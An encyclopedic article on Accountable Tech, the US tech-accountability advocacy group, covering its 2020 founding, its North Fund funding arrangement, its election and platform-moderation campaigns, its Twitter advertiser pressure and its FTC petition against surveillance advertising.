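# Accountable Tech: its founding in 2020, its campaigns and its closure in 2025

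## Setting up the group: founders, purpose and money

Accountable Tech was a small American advocacy group that campaigned from 2020 to 2025 to curb the power of large technology companies. Jesse Lehrich and Nicole Gill, both veterans of progressive politics, launched it in May 2020 to press social media companies over false and manipulative content. It later opposed the companies' business model, campaigned for children's safety laws and, from 2023, addressed artificial intelligence. In August 2025 it announced that it was winding down, and it has since closed.

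Accountable Tech mainly targeted platforms, online services such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) that carry and rank users' posts. Much of the early argument was about content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform removes, labels or shows to fewer people. The group used rapid response, a method from election campaigns in which staff answer an event within hours or days with statements, adverts and quotes for reporters.

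### The week of the launch

On 26 May 2020 Twitter for the first time attached a warning to posts by President Donald Trump, who had claimed without foundation that voting by mail would lead to widespread fraud. The company left the posts up but added a link reading "Get the facts". According to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Trump, Twitter enters uncharted water*, Twitter had created the link two weeks earlier for false claims about COVID-19. In WHYY's *Twitter points users to fact checks of Trump tweets for the first time* (2020), a Twitter spokesman told NPR that the posts misled readers about the voting process but broke no rule, because they did not directly try to dissuade people from voting. Facebook, by contrast, paid attention to fact-checkers on most subjects but refused to downgrade statements by politicians, PolitiFact noted.

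Trump responded the next morning by threatening to regulate platforms heavily or close them down. The American death toll from COVID-19 had just passed 100,000, and the presidential election was just over five months away. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter becomes Trump’s latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (2020) covered the dispute on 27 May and ended by reporting that Lehrich and Gill were forming a group to make tech companies fight "the proliferation of online misinformation, deception, and manipulation."

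The same article helps explain why such a campaign would target companies. The First Amendment bars the US government from restricting speech but lets private firms set their own rules, and the Communications Decency Act of 1996 frees internet companies from responsibility for what their users post. The companies faced little oversight or legal liability, but they could still be influenced by public pressure, and the Los Angeles Times judged them increasingly susceptible to it. Accountable Tech began applying that pressure two days after its launch, with a statement praising Twitter and criticising Facebook. Four days later it was buying adverts on Facebook aimed at Facebook's own employees.

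Idealist's *Accountable Tech* page, a listing on a site for nonprofit jobs, gives a fuller statement of the group's purpose. It blames how platforms make their money, whereas the launch statement complained about what was on them. The group argued that platforms earn money through surveillance advertising, the critics' name for adverts targeted by tracking and profiling people across services. Because more attention means more data and more adverts, the companies build algorithms that maximise engagement. In the group's account, those algorithms reward outrageous material and sort people into like-minded circles, which leaves citizens without the "shared baseline of facts" that democracy needs. The group proposed "long-term structural reform". The listing has no date, but its stress on advertising suggests that it comes from 2021 or later, when the group took up that cause.

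Charlie Sykes, a conservative former radio host and critic of President Trump, disagreed with the diagnosis. He told the Los Angeles Times that Trump himself was the source of the trouble and would keep his audience even if Twitter banned him. In a 2018 Pew survey that the newspaper cited, 64% of Republicans said technology companies favoured liberal views over conservative ones. Those Republicans were bound to see a new group asking for stricter moderation as partisan, especially given its founders' careers.

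### The founders

Lehrich had been the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. His Tech Policy Press biography, *Jesse Lehrich*, credits him with a decade in political communications and with being on the team that managed the campaign's response to "Russia's information warfare operation". Russian agents had used hacked emails and fake social media accounts to interfere in that election. He knew how to get a quote into the day's news, and reporters quoted him often in the group's first year.

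Opponents read Lehrich's career differently. The Washington Times (2020), a conservative newspaper, introduced him that September as a former Clinton staffer who blamed Big Tech for Trump's rise and wanted the companies to help "dethrone him online". The newspaper inferred this motive, but Lehrich's link to Clinton was never a secret. In December 2020 the group became an official partner of Onward Together, the organisation Clinton founded after her defeat, and Lehrich called her "a trailblazing voice" in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Joining Onward Together* (2020).

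Gill had a background in organising. Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* page says she led national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defence of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that Republicans tried to repeal in 2017. Her tax work was on the Tax March, demonstrations held on 15 April 2017 to demand that Trump release his tax returns.

Accounts differ on whether Gill founded the Tax March or ran it, and the second is the safer description. Regan (2017), in *Tax March protests call for the release of Trump’s returns*, traced the idea to a tweet that Jennifer Taub, a professor at Vermont Law School, sent the day after the Women's March in January. Taub told a reporter, in Gant News' *From tweets to the streets* (2017), that she had written 140 characters or fewer and was no organiser. Within a few days she had contacted Frank Lesser,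 a comedian who had suggested something similar, and organisers had formed an executive committee and put up a website. Gill's name appears later, after the march had become a standing organisation. A press release from Not One Penny (2018), a coalition against the Republican tax plan, gives her title as "Tax March Executive Director". Turning a viral moment into a coalition with a staff and a message took a different skill from Lehrich's, and Accountable Tech relied on it heavily once it began to assemble alliances of dozens of groups.

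Gill had also worked as campaign director at The Hub Project, according to InfluenceWatch, an online database run by conservative critics of such groups. The Hub Project was housed at the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large progressive funder, so Gill had already worked within the kind of legal arrangement that she and Lehrich now chose.

### A project of the North Fund

The two founders set up Accountable Tech as a project of the North Fund, a Washington organisation founded in late 2018, rather than as its own nonprofit.

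The North Fund is a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the US tax code for "social welfare" organisations. ProPublica's *North Fund* page, part of a public database of nonprofit tax filings, lists it in that category and states that gifts to it are not tax-deductible. In exchange, a 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without the limits placed on charities. It may also keep its donors' names from the public, which a political committee may not.

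The North Fund, a registered nonprofit, acted as the group's fiscal sponsor. In the usual form of this arrangement, the project is not a separate legal entity. Donors give money to the sponsor and earmark it for the project. The sponsor employs the staff, signs the contracts and pays the bills, normally for a fee. It also files one annual tax return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) covering all its projects, which don't file their own.

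The arrangement suited a group starting in late May of an election year. New nonprofits have to incorporate, find a board, open bank accounts and set up a payroll, and the voting might have been over by the time Lehrich and Gill had done all that. The freedom to lobby mattered less at first, when the group was targeting companies, than after it began working for bills. The arrangement also gave donors privacy. The disadvantage for outsiders is that Accountable Tech never published accounts of its own, so they cannot look up its annual income or what it paid its executive director, or compare what its campaigns cost with what they achieved.

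In July 2021 the Axios article *Dark money fights dark money* reported that the budget of the sponsor, the North Fund, had risen from $9.3 million in 2019 to nearly $50 million in 2020. The article drew on records the fund had filed with state regulators in Montana. Nearly $18 million of the 2020 money went to other progressive groups. The fund had also paid for ballot campaigns to legalise marijuana in Montana, expand paid leave in Colorado and change how Missouri draws its electoral districts. It had no website, and its address was a shared workspace. In March 2021 it had defeated an attempt by Montana officials to make it name its donors.

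"Dark money" is the American term for political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The headline was about the inconsistency of progressive groups using such money while campaigning for laws against it. Jim Gerstein, the North Fund's president, declined to name any backers. He wrote that the fund followed every disclosure requirement and that "donors decide for themselves whether to disclose their contributions". Just Democracy, a voting rights group under the same umbrella, defended itself more candidly, saying it would use every tool it had until it changed the rules.

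That charge of inconsistency fits Just Democracy better than it fits Accountable Tech, because Just Democracy was lobbying for stricter disclosure by politically active nonprofits, while Accountable Tech mostly wanted openness from companies. Still, Accountable Tech listed its cause on Idealist as "Transparency & Oversight", and its critics could fairly ask why this should apply to Facebook's algorithms but not to the group's own funders.

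A harsher version came from the conservative Washington Free Beacon, whose article *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* treated Accountable Tech as one of several aliases of the North Fund, alongside a Wisconsin campaign that had spent $4 million on television adverts against Senator Ron Johnson. "Alias" is a stretch, because Lehrich and Gill campaigned under their own names from the first day and at least one funder publicly listed the group as a project of the North Fund. But someone who saw an Accountable Tech advert would have had no reason to think of the North Fund, and the article illustrates a drawback of sponsorship that founders may not weigh at the start, which is that critics can hold the sponsor's other projects against a group.

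The North Fund now has a website, where it posted its tax return for 2023 (North Fund, 2024). The paperwork names Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that handled administration for several large progressive funds, but the return still reports on the fund as a whole.

### What can be traced of the budget

The North Fund's totals are not Accountable Tech's budget. The $50 million of 2020 paid for ballot measures, grants to other organisations and several unrelated projects, so it is far larger than the group's own resources.

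North Fund's 2022 *Form 990*, the annual return that most US nonprofits must file, gives a better idea of the scale. It lists $1,255,684 of spending on "technology and innovation", about 3% of the nearly $43 million the fund spent on all its programmes. That work covers data privacy, corporate accountability and accurate information online, which closely matches Accountable Tech's agenda. But the group was probably not the only project under the heading. Grantable's *North Fund* page, which compiles grants from IRS filings, shows $780,000 arriving in the same year for something called the Tech Justice Action Fund. If North Fund booked all of Accountable Tech's programme work under technology, the group's programme spending in 2022 was at most $1.26 million and may have been much less.

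The group's name appears in a few grant records. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, approved $100,000 for "Accountable Tech, a project of North Fund" on 1 September 2023 and another $250,000 on 4 October. That month the Ford Foundation also approved a one-year grant of $200,000 to a sister body, the Accountable Tech Education Fund. The grant was for organising advocates from technology, labour and climate groups around AI governance, according to the Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund* grant record.

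The Ford money went to a different sponsor because US law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying. Advocacy groups therefore often keep a charitable arm for research and education alongside the arm that lobbies. New Venture Fund's *Form 990* (2024) describes the organisation as a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities, that offers fiscal sponsorship. The three grants, approved within about two months, total $550,000. That is large compared with the 2022 technology figure, and it suggests that a few institutional funders mattered a good deal to the group, however much it raised from the "grassroots support" it asked for on its website.

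Grantable lists $104.9 million in grants to the North Fund from 31 grantmakers. About four fifths came from two other intermediaries, New Venture Fund ($45.0 million) and the Sixteen Thirty Fund ($40.5 million). Both collect money from other donors and pass it on, and neither has to disclose those donors publicly. How much of this money reached Accountable Tech is unknown.

### Staff, the 2023 summit and Lehrich's departure

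At its launch the group presented only its founders to the public, with Gill as executive director from the first weeks. By October 2020 the New York Times had described it as a nonprofit that included former Facebook employees, former election officials and members of Clinton's 2016 campaign, in an item kept in Accountable Tech's *Newsroom* archive. A reliable headcount is hard to find for any year, though the group called itself "a small team" to the end.

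The clearest sign of growth came in May 2023, when the Washington Post reported five hires at once, in an item reproduced in Accountable Tech's *In the News* (2023). Robbie Dornbush became chief of staff after working for the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. Bianca Recto came from the media start-up More Perfect Union to run communications. Nash Alam became senior campaign manager, Alyssa Sanchez operations manager and Alison Rice campaign manager for youth initiatives. Rice had worked with the Tax March and, like Gill, with The Hub Project. Hiring a chief of staff and an operations manager suggests that the group expected to last beyond the next election. It made these hires before receiving the Omidyar and Ford grants that autumn.

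In December 2023 the group held its first summit, in Washington. The speakers included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Rohit Chopra, head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's internal research. Members of Design It For Us, a youth coalition that the group had helped to start, also spoke. *2023 was a critical year for Accountable Tech* (Dornbush, 2023) lists Hillary Clinton and Senator Cory Booker among the participants, and Accountable Tech's *About Our Impact* page says they appeared by video. Attracting two serving heads of federal agencies in person was a considerable achievement for an organisation three and a half years old, though it gave the group access to only one administration, which left office thirteen months later.

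Lehrich gave up day-to-day work between 2023 and the autumn of 2024. He was still speaking for the group in 2023, when he commented on X's dismissal of its election staff. In Accountable Tech's *Misinformation research is under attack. So what’s the plan for 2024?* (2023), an extract from a press article, he also explains how "his organization" had had to adapt. From late 2024, the statements in the Accountable Tech newsroom come from Gill, and the press quotes from her or campaign staff. The last version of the group's leadership page lists Gill, Dornbush, Rice (by then campaigns director) and Kenya Juarez (digital director), but not Lehrich.

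## Pressing companies quickly: adverts, elections and advertisers

Accountable Tech began small, with no legal power over the companies it wanted to change. Rapid response suited it, because a pointed advert costs little and on the right day reporters will repeat it for nothing. Its campaigns in 2020 mostly followed the same steps:

1. Pick an event that is already in the news.
2. Find something the company has said that conflicts with what it is doing.
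3. Choose a small audience whose opinion matters to the company.
4. Buy cheap adverts aimed at that audience.
5. Give the story to a reporter.
6. Attach a demand.

### An advert for Facebook's own staff

On 2 June 2020, Facebook was facing a revolt by its employees. President Trump had written in a post about the unrest after the police killing of George Floyd that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Facebook left the post up, and some employees walked out on 1 June.

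The next day the group began spending "five figures" on Facebook adverts shown to people who listed Facebook as their employer. According to Axios' *Nonprofit targets Facebook employees in new ad campaign*, the adverts ran mainly in Menlo Park, Austin, Washington and New York, where most of the staff worked. The adverts quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, on the standards he had promised to keep. Accountable Tech said in its press release that it had placed them ahead of a staff meeting that day, where Zuckerberg was to answer the complaints.

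A five-figure budget buys very little national advertising, but it can reach many of one company's employees, and the Axios article reached people who never saw the adverts. The campaign's weakness was its demand, which asked employees to press for better handling of harmful content but named no rule that Facebook should change. Facebook kept the post up, and the group could not claim to have started the staff revolt because employees had walked out before the adverts ran. The campaign also relied on Facebook's ability to target people by their personal details, a business the group would petition regulators to restrict the following year.

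Some responses did not involve paid adverts. When Trump suggested on 30 July that the election might be delayed, Lehrich issued a statement the same day, Accountable Tech's *Facebook and Twitter Must Act on Election Disinformation* (2020). Neither company acted on Trump's post.

Lehrich told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the group focused "disproportionately" on Facebook because of the company's conduct and reach (*Former Clinton Aide Kickstarts Ad Crusade Against Facebook's Oversight Board*).

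### "Speak up or step down"

The group's next target was the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook had set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. Facebook had named the first 20 members in May, but the board would not start work until late autumn. On 30 June the group announced $25,000 of adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn aimed at five American members and the people around them, plus Google adverts for anyone searching for the board. Solon (2020) reported the campaign for NBC News in *Months before it starts, Facebook's oversight board is already under fire*. One advert read "Pam Karlan: Speak up or step down from the oversight board."

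The specific demand this time was that members insist on real authority or resign. The complaints behind it were largely accurate. At first the board could hear appeals only about posts that Facebook had removed, so users could not appeal about a post like Trump's, which had been left up. The board could also take 90 days to decide a case. Accountable Tech added in its own release that the board had no say over the algorithms that rank posts. A spokeswoman for the board told Solon that the delay was "pretty old news", that Facebook's staff could refer posts the company had left up, and that users would be able to appeal about them later.

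The advert about Michael McConnell, by contrast, said he had used a racial epithet and refused to apologise, and that he "has to go", without indicating that he had been quoting someone. McConnell, a Stanford law professor and former federal judge who co-chaired the board, had read aloud a quotation containing a racial slur in a class on the making of the Constitution. He had already defended himself in an email to the Washington Post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, saying that he had explained the history behind the passage, told students that the words were not his own and "condemned their use". The advert is hard to reconcile with Lehrich's statement to Solon that the goal was not "to make personal attacks on board members".

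McConnell was also an odd choice of opponent, because conservatives were attacking him too. In May, The Washington Times (2020) had reported their fear that the board would silence Trump's supporters.

The group and its allies followed up on 20 July with an open letter to the five members. According to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Leaders Concerned by Facebook Oversight Board's Limited Authority* (2020), three senior House Democrats wrote to all 20 members in August with much the same worry about the board's limited power. McConnell stayed on the board.

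### The Election Integrity Roadmap

On 10 September the group published a fuller set of demands, the Election Integrity Roadmap, covering the period from early voting to the certification of the results. Accountable Tech put $250,000 into two months of advertising for it, ten times the cost of the Oversight Board adverts, and added a petition. The Roadmap's supporters included Protect Democracy, Mozilla and Sahar Massachi, a former engineer on Facebook's election team. In October the group took the campaign to television, booking an advert on CNN around the vice-presidential debate, as SFist (2020) reported.

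The first main proposal was a strike system, under which a platform would penalise an account more heavily each time it broke the election rules. The group's later *Model Election Integrity Strike System*, from September 2023, gives a worked example. After a first violation, the user gets a warning. After a second, other people see a notice before they share the user's posts. After a third, the user cannot advertise or earn money for a time, and the platform temporarily stops recommending the account. After a fourth, the platform puts every post behind a warning and removes the reshare buttons until the election season ends. The user can appeal against any strike and keep posting throughout.

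The second proposal, "Platform Poll Watchers", would give state election directors and nonprofits with relevant expertise special powers to promote reliable information and answer false claims as they spread. The group also wanted Facebook and Twitter to turn off algorithmic curation, such as lists of trending topics, from 20 October through the election.

Preclearance was the most contentious idea. On election day, platforms would hold election-related posts from accounts with 250,000 or more followers until a person had checked them for incitement or false claims about voting. The Washington Times objected that this would undermine the internet's orientation towards free speech, and quoted Lehrich's reply that "being neutral is nothing to be proud of" where truth, hate or democracy is at stake. His reply is a better answer to complaints about bias than to the objection that lawful political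 speech would be checked before anyone could read it.

On 26 October, Accountable Tech and its partners gave a better answer by publishing a narrower version of the preclearance plan. It covered federal candidates and accounts with more than 100,000 followers, but only if they had already broken election rules. Reviewers would release most posts within ten minutes, publish false claims about voting behind a warning, and block only the worst posts, such as those inciting violence. The group compared the plan to the short delay broadcasters already use for live events, and to the Voting Rights Act, which had made states with a history of discrimination clear new voting laws in advance. The second comparison is weak because the Act restrained governments, whereas the plan would restrain speakers, including people running against the government.

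Human Rights Watch's *Can Social Media Platforms Stop Electoral Disinformation and Respect Free Speech?* offers a useful test for such rules, though it does not discuss the Roadmap. Under this test, restrictions should be necessary and proportionate, and users should get notice and a chance to appeal. The October version was more proportionate than the September one, but Accountable Tech mentioned no appeal in it. The group had a reasonable case that restrictions were necessary because, as Human Rights Watch also noted, labels often arrive after a post has spread widely.

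### Facebook's group recommendations

On 29 September Accountable Tech and 12 other organisations demanded that Facebook stop recommending groups to its users until officials had certified the election results. Facebook groups are forums that people join around a shared interest, and many are private. Accountable Tech's *Broad Coalition Urges Facebook To #StopGroupRecs Until Election Results Are Certified* (2020) again used the company's own words, quoting a 2016 Facebook presentation: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". The Wall Street Journal had revealed the presentation in May. Mozilla had started its own petition a few days before the joint campaign.

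A month later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Ed Markey asked Zuckerberg whether he would stop group recommendations until the results were certified. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had already stopped them for political and social issue groups. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Quietly Suspended Political Group Recommendations Ahead Of The US Presidential Election* confirmed the change, which the company had not announced. Facebook described the halt as temporary and would not say when it had begun.

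In January 2021, Yin and Ng (2021) reported in The Markup article *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* that Facebook was still recommending such groups despite its promise. Within days, Facebook pledged to stop permanently. Senator Edward Markey said in a statement that Facebook was "heeding my calls" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2021). The campaigners had called for the halt before the hearing, but reporters showed that Facebook had not fully carried it out.

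### Did platforms adopt the group's proposals?

Accountable Tech later wrote that, under "extreme public pressure", platforms had brought in temporary measures, "many of which we'd proposed" in the Roadmap. It listed warnings that users must click through, limits on sharing, pauses on fast-spreading posts, tougher Twitter rules for repeat offenders and influential users, and algorithmic tools that Facebook and Twitter had temporarily switched off. It did not list poll watchers or preclearance, the Roadmap's most unusual ideas.

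The dates undercut part of this, because Facebook announced its main election measures on 3 September, a week before the Roadmap. Fortune (2020) reported that the company would block new political adverts in the final week, remove false claims about voting and add links to official results when candidates declared victory early. A newsletter copied on TechYes dates Facebook's limit on forwarding messages to the same day. Twitter published its expanded election rules on 10 September, the same day as the Roadmap, according to MPR News' *Twitter's new rules aim to prevent confusion around the 2020 vote* (2020). The group cannot have caused these steps unless it had lobbied for them privately.

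Twitter's announcement of 9 October fits the claim better. The company said it would put misleading posts by American politicians, and by American accounts with more than 100,000 followers, behind a warning and turn off likes, replies and simple retweets for them. From 20 October it would also stop showing people posts merely because someone they followed had liked them. Twitter therefore began cutting back its recommendations on the date the group had proposed (Twitter, 2020), but it did much less than the group wanted, and two weeks before polling day was an obvious time to start. *Additional steps we're taking ahead of the 2020 US Election* (Gadde and Baykpour, 2020) also lists an earlier measure, a warning notice for rule-breaking politicians that Twitter had had since June 2019. If either side borrowed the 100,000-follower threshold, it was probably the group, which lowered its own threshold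 for preclearance to that number more than two weeks after Twitter had used it.

Many others were making similar demands. After a meeting on 30 July, Kreiss, Eisenstat and a group of academics and other experts urged platforms to enforce their voting rules against politicians and make their labels clearer. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a separate group of academics and activists, spent October attacking Facebook. The board's spokeswoman told Abril (2020), in *Facebook's fight against outside oversight*, that one aim was "to be a complete pain in the ass to Facebook". The companies also had their own reasons to act. Axios' *Tech's election-season survival plan* (2020) described them as trying to avoid blame for any trouble in November.

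So the group's claim is true if it means that platforms did things the group had also proposed, but much weaker if it means that the group influenced them. The group gathered ideas that were already circulating, attached dates to them and added to the pressure, but none of the evidence shows that a company acted because of the Roadmap. The strongest candidate is the halt to recommending groups to users, and even there Mozilla, Markey and the press have at least as good a claim to credit.

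### Twitter's advertisers

When Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, the group turned to advertisers, seeking more leverage than employees or board members could provide. Advertising had brought in 90% of Twitter's revenue in 2021, according to Bove (2023). In early May, Accountable Tech, Media Matters and UltraViolet led 26 organisations in writing to the company's largest advertisers. They asked the advertisers to demand that Musk keep banned accounts off the platform, make its algorithms accountable and preserve researchers' access to data, and to withdraw their money if he refused, as reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *26 groups call on Twitter's top advertisers to demand non-negotiable requirements* (2022).

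Musk replied in a public post, quoted by Gizmodo, "Who funds these organizations that want to control your access to information?" and called for an investigation. Gill told Gizmodo that, judging by the reply, Musk did not appear willing to accept the safeguards. The exchange brought the campaign far more attention than a letter usually gets, but it also drew attention to the group's undisclosed donors, and Fox Business' *Clinton-linked dark money group targeted Twitter advertisers amid Elon Musk's takeover* took up that subject.

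The group next tried to prevent the sale with a "Stop the Deal" coalition, which lobbied regulators, investors and Congress. The effort failed, as Gill acknowledged in her review of the year, and Musk completed the purchase in late October. Within days, the group, Free Press and Media Matters launched #StopToxicTwitter. In Accountable Tech's *Open Letter to Twitter's Top 20 Advertisers* (2022), dated 1 November, the three groups quoted Musk's promise that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape" and warned companies including Apple, Coca-Cola and Disney not to believe it. They asked the companies to commit publicly to stop advertising if he weakened Twitter's protections.

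Gill (2022) wrote in *A look back on Accountable Tech's year* that more than half of Twitter's top 100 advertisers had stopped advertising there by late December. She did not say how the advertisers were counted. They left after the campaign began, but that does not show that they left because of it.

Advertisers had other reasons to leave Twitter. Musk had fired its head of legal policy, trust and safety, was threatening deep staff cuts, and had shared and then deleted a homophobic post, all of which Accountable Tech cited when it announced the letter. IPG, an advertising company that manages about $40 billion of marketing, told its clients to pause their spending on Twitter because of concerns about moderation. Those clients included Walmart, American Express and Spotify, Fortune (2022) reported. A recommendation from the firm that places a company's adverts probably influences that company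 more than an open letter does, though the letter may have made the risk harder to ignore.

Musk put much of the blame for the losses on the activists, accusing them on 4 November of trying "to destroy free speech in America". But he had an interest in blaming outsiders, and the group had its own interest in taking credit.

The losses were real, and Musk later suggested that the company had been close to bankruptcy when he bought it. Yet the group did not get what it had originally demanded. Musk restored many banned accounts, including Trump's, and in 2023 he dismissed the platform's election team.

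### How companies undid the changes

Companies can reverse changes they make voluntarily. Facebook suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, then said in June that the suspension would last at least two years. Accountable Tech responded with Keep Trump Off Facebook, a campaign to make the ban permanent. The campaign quoted Zuckerberg's statement that Trump had used the platform to "incite violent insurrection against a democratically elected government". Meta, Facebook's parent company, let Trump return in early 2023 and lifted the last special restrictions on his accounts in 2024, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*. In June 2023, YouTube also stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election.

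The group changed its approach in September 2023, when its paper *Democracy By Design* proposed "content-agnostic" measures, which would work without anyone judging whether a post was true. One was a circuit breaker, which would briefly stop a platform's algorithms from promoting any post that was spreading unusually fast. Another would remove the share button once people had reshared a post several times. The group cited internal Meta research that found users were four times as likely to see falsehoods in a reshare of a reshare as in the news feed generally.

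This was also the group's most considered reply to the free-speech objection. A platform could slow a rumour without deciding who was lying, and the group called the usual argument a "false choice between censorship and inaction". Its proposals no longer included preclearance. The label "content-agnostic" did not fit all of them, though, because platforms would still have to judge content to put warnings on misleading election posts or ban deceptive AI-made videos of politicians.

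In March 2024 the group scored ten platforms against these proposals, using their published policies as of 16 February. Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2024) gave four points for a sufficient policy, two for a partial one and none for no policy, and left out recommendations that did not apply. Facebook, for example, earned 38 of 72 possible points, or 53%. No platform scored above 62%.

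| Platform | Slowing and labelling posts | Countering manipulation | Transparency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 57% | 75% | 58% | 62% |
| Facebook | 57% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Snapchat | 58% | 50% | 17% | 41% |
| Instagram | 29% | 50% | 33% | 36% |
| YouTube | 29% | 60% | 17% | 33% |
| Threads | 14% | 63% | 8% | 24% |
| LinkedIn | 14% | 40% | 17% | 22% |
| X | 36% | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| Discord | 14% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
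| Nextdoor | 7% | 50% | 0% | 17% |

The group announced that all ten were "failing", but it had written the test and chosen the pass mark. It graded written rules and could not see how well companies enforced them. X tied with LinkedIn and beat Discord despite having got rid of its election team. The scores are more useful as a list of gaps. For instance, no platform with a public feed fully limited repeated resharing. An email kept by Political Emails shows that the group also sent the scores to supporters with an appeal for money.

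In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on hate speech. Accountable Tech campaigned unsuccessfully for Meta to reverse course and keep the fact-checkers. The decision surprised the Oversight Board, according to *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* (Hetzner, 2025). Michael McConnell was among the members who voiced concern.

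## Seeking binding rules: petitions, product tests and children's safety laws

By early 2021 Accountable Tech had spent most of a year asking platforms to moderate better, but most of the changes it won were temporary. A company could also remove one kind of harmful post while its algorithms promoted another. The group therefore turned to what it saw as the cause, the money platforms make from adverts targeted with personal data. It also turned to governments, which could impose rules that companies could not withdraw. After the arguments over preclearance, a ban on a type of advertising was also attractive because nobody would have to decide which posts were true.

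### The coalition against surveillance advertising

On 22 March 2021 Accountable Tech and the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly organisation, launched a coalition to ban surveillance advertising. They timed the launch for the week when technology chief executives were due to testify to a House committee. The press release, carried in Common Dreams' *Dozens of Advocacy Groups Launch Coalition to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2021), refers to "more than three dozen" members but lists 35. Members included Common Sense Media, which advises parents, and LULAC, a Latino civil rights organisation. The coalition later grew to more than 50 members.

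In their joint statement, the members repeated the group's argument that this business rewards platforms for promoting whatever holds attention. They added that the companies use the same personal profiles to choose which posts and adverts people see, and they blamed Facebook and Google for taking the advertising revenue that had once supported local newspapers. These arguments gave groups concerned with privacy, monopoly, children and journalism a common demand, though they acknowledged there was "no silver bullet".

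The argument about attention is incomplete, because a platform that sold adverts without using personal data would still earn more when people stayed longer, as commercial television does. A ban would make each minute of attention less valuable and remove one reason to collect data, but platforms would still have an incentive to hold people's attention.

Accountable Tech later wrote that it had "coined the term" surveillance advertising that spring, but this is doubtful. In *Profit over Privacy*, a history of online advertising that traces the practice to the 1990s, the media scholar Matthew Crain (2021) uses the phrase throughout and introduces it as "what I call surveillance advertising". Although the book came out in September 2021, six months after the coalition's launch, academic books take many months to edit and print, and one of its chapters is called "Surveillance Advertising Takes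 Shape". Crain very probably chose the phrase without the group's help.

The idea was older than Accountable Tech. In 2018 the journalist David Dayen argued for banning targeted adverts, and Maréchal, in *Targeted Advertising Is Ruining the Internet and Breaking the World*, blamed the business model for company decisions that were "toxic to society". The group has a better claim to having made "surveillance advertising" a political slogan. An FTC commissioner used the phrase in the title of a speech in October 2021, and in January 2022 three Democrats in Congress introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which never passed.

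### The FTC petition

In September 2021 Accountable Tech sent a rulemaking petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, formally asking it to write a new binding rule.

The law that governs the FTC forbids both "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Accountable Tech's *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Surveillance Advertising* (2021) relies on the competition ban, although tracking people across the internet sounds more like an unfair practice. Since 1975 Congress has made the FTC follow extra procedures when it writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 1980 it stopped the agency from using that power to regulate children's advertising. The group chose competition because, in its reading, neither restriction applies to competition rules, so the FTC could simply publish a proposal,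 take comments and issue a final rule.

The FTC had used this power only once, in 1967, for a rule about discrimination in the men's and boys' tailored clothing trade. The group argued that the power remained valid despite its long disuse, citing a 1973 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld it. It also cited a 2020 article by Rohit Chopra and Lina Khan that argued for such rules. Khan had since become chair of the FTC, in June 2021.

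Having chosen competition law, the group had to show that the loss of privacy was a competitive harm. It treated personal data as the price of a free service. A company that collects more data for the same service has, on this view, raised its price, which a company with strong rivals could not easily do. The group attacked three kinds of conduct:

- **Extracting data from captive users.** Facebook and Google promised privacy while they had competitors, the group argued, and weakened their protections once leaving had become costly for users.
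- **Combining data across businesses.** A company can use what it learns from one service to gain an advantage in another. The group gave Google, Facebook and Amazon as examples.
- **Suppressing rivals.** The group accused the companies of exclusive dealing, which means restricting customers or partners from doing business with competitors, and of collusion with one another.

The group argued that more data made adverts more valuable, that the revenue and reach helped a company enter new markets, and that those markets supplied more data. It said smaller companies then had to copy the tracking to survive. As evidence, it estimated that Facebook and Google held about three quarters of the $140 billion US digital advertising market in 2020, or roughly 90% when combined with Amazon.

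The group concluded that lawsuits against individual abuses would be too slow and that a narrow rule would not stop the cycle. Accountable Tech (2021) therefore asked the FTC to ban platforms from using personal data to deliver adverts. Under the proposal, platforms could still sell adverts based on a search or the content of a page. A shoe company could advertise beside an article about marathons, but could not track the article's readers to show them adverts on other sites.

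The group announced the petition on 28 September 2021, less than two weeks after the FTC introduced a new procedure for handling such requests. The FTC's copy is stamped as filed on 3 December. The agency invited public comments in late December and accepted them until 26 January 2022.

### The case against a ban, and for it

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association of more than 700 media, advertising and technology companies, submitted a scathing reply. IAB (2022) argued that targeted adverts help small businesses compete because they are cheap. Reaching a thousand people cost about $2.80 with data-driven digital adverts, $35 with prime-time television and $300 by direct mail. It also cited research finding that the price of publishers' advertising space could fall by as much as 52% without targeting. It argued that a ban would hurt the news outlets Accountable Tech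 wanted to save and give the largest companies an even bigger share of the market. It said Europe's 2018 data protection law had helped large companies at the expense of small ones.

That last argument is serious, because Google and Facebook could still sell adverts using information people give them directly, such as their searches, while smaller sites often depend on data from elsewhere. Other parts of the IAB's case were weaker. It credited advertising and the internet economy it supports with $2.45 trillion of American output in 2020, but a ban on one kind of targeting would not have wiped out the internet economy. Its claim that Apple's tracking restrictions had raised the cost of finding a new customer tenfold relied on a figure from one loose-leaf tea company.

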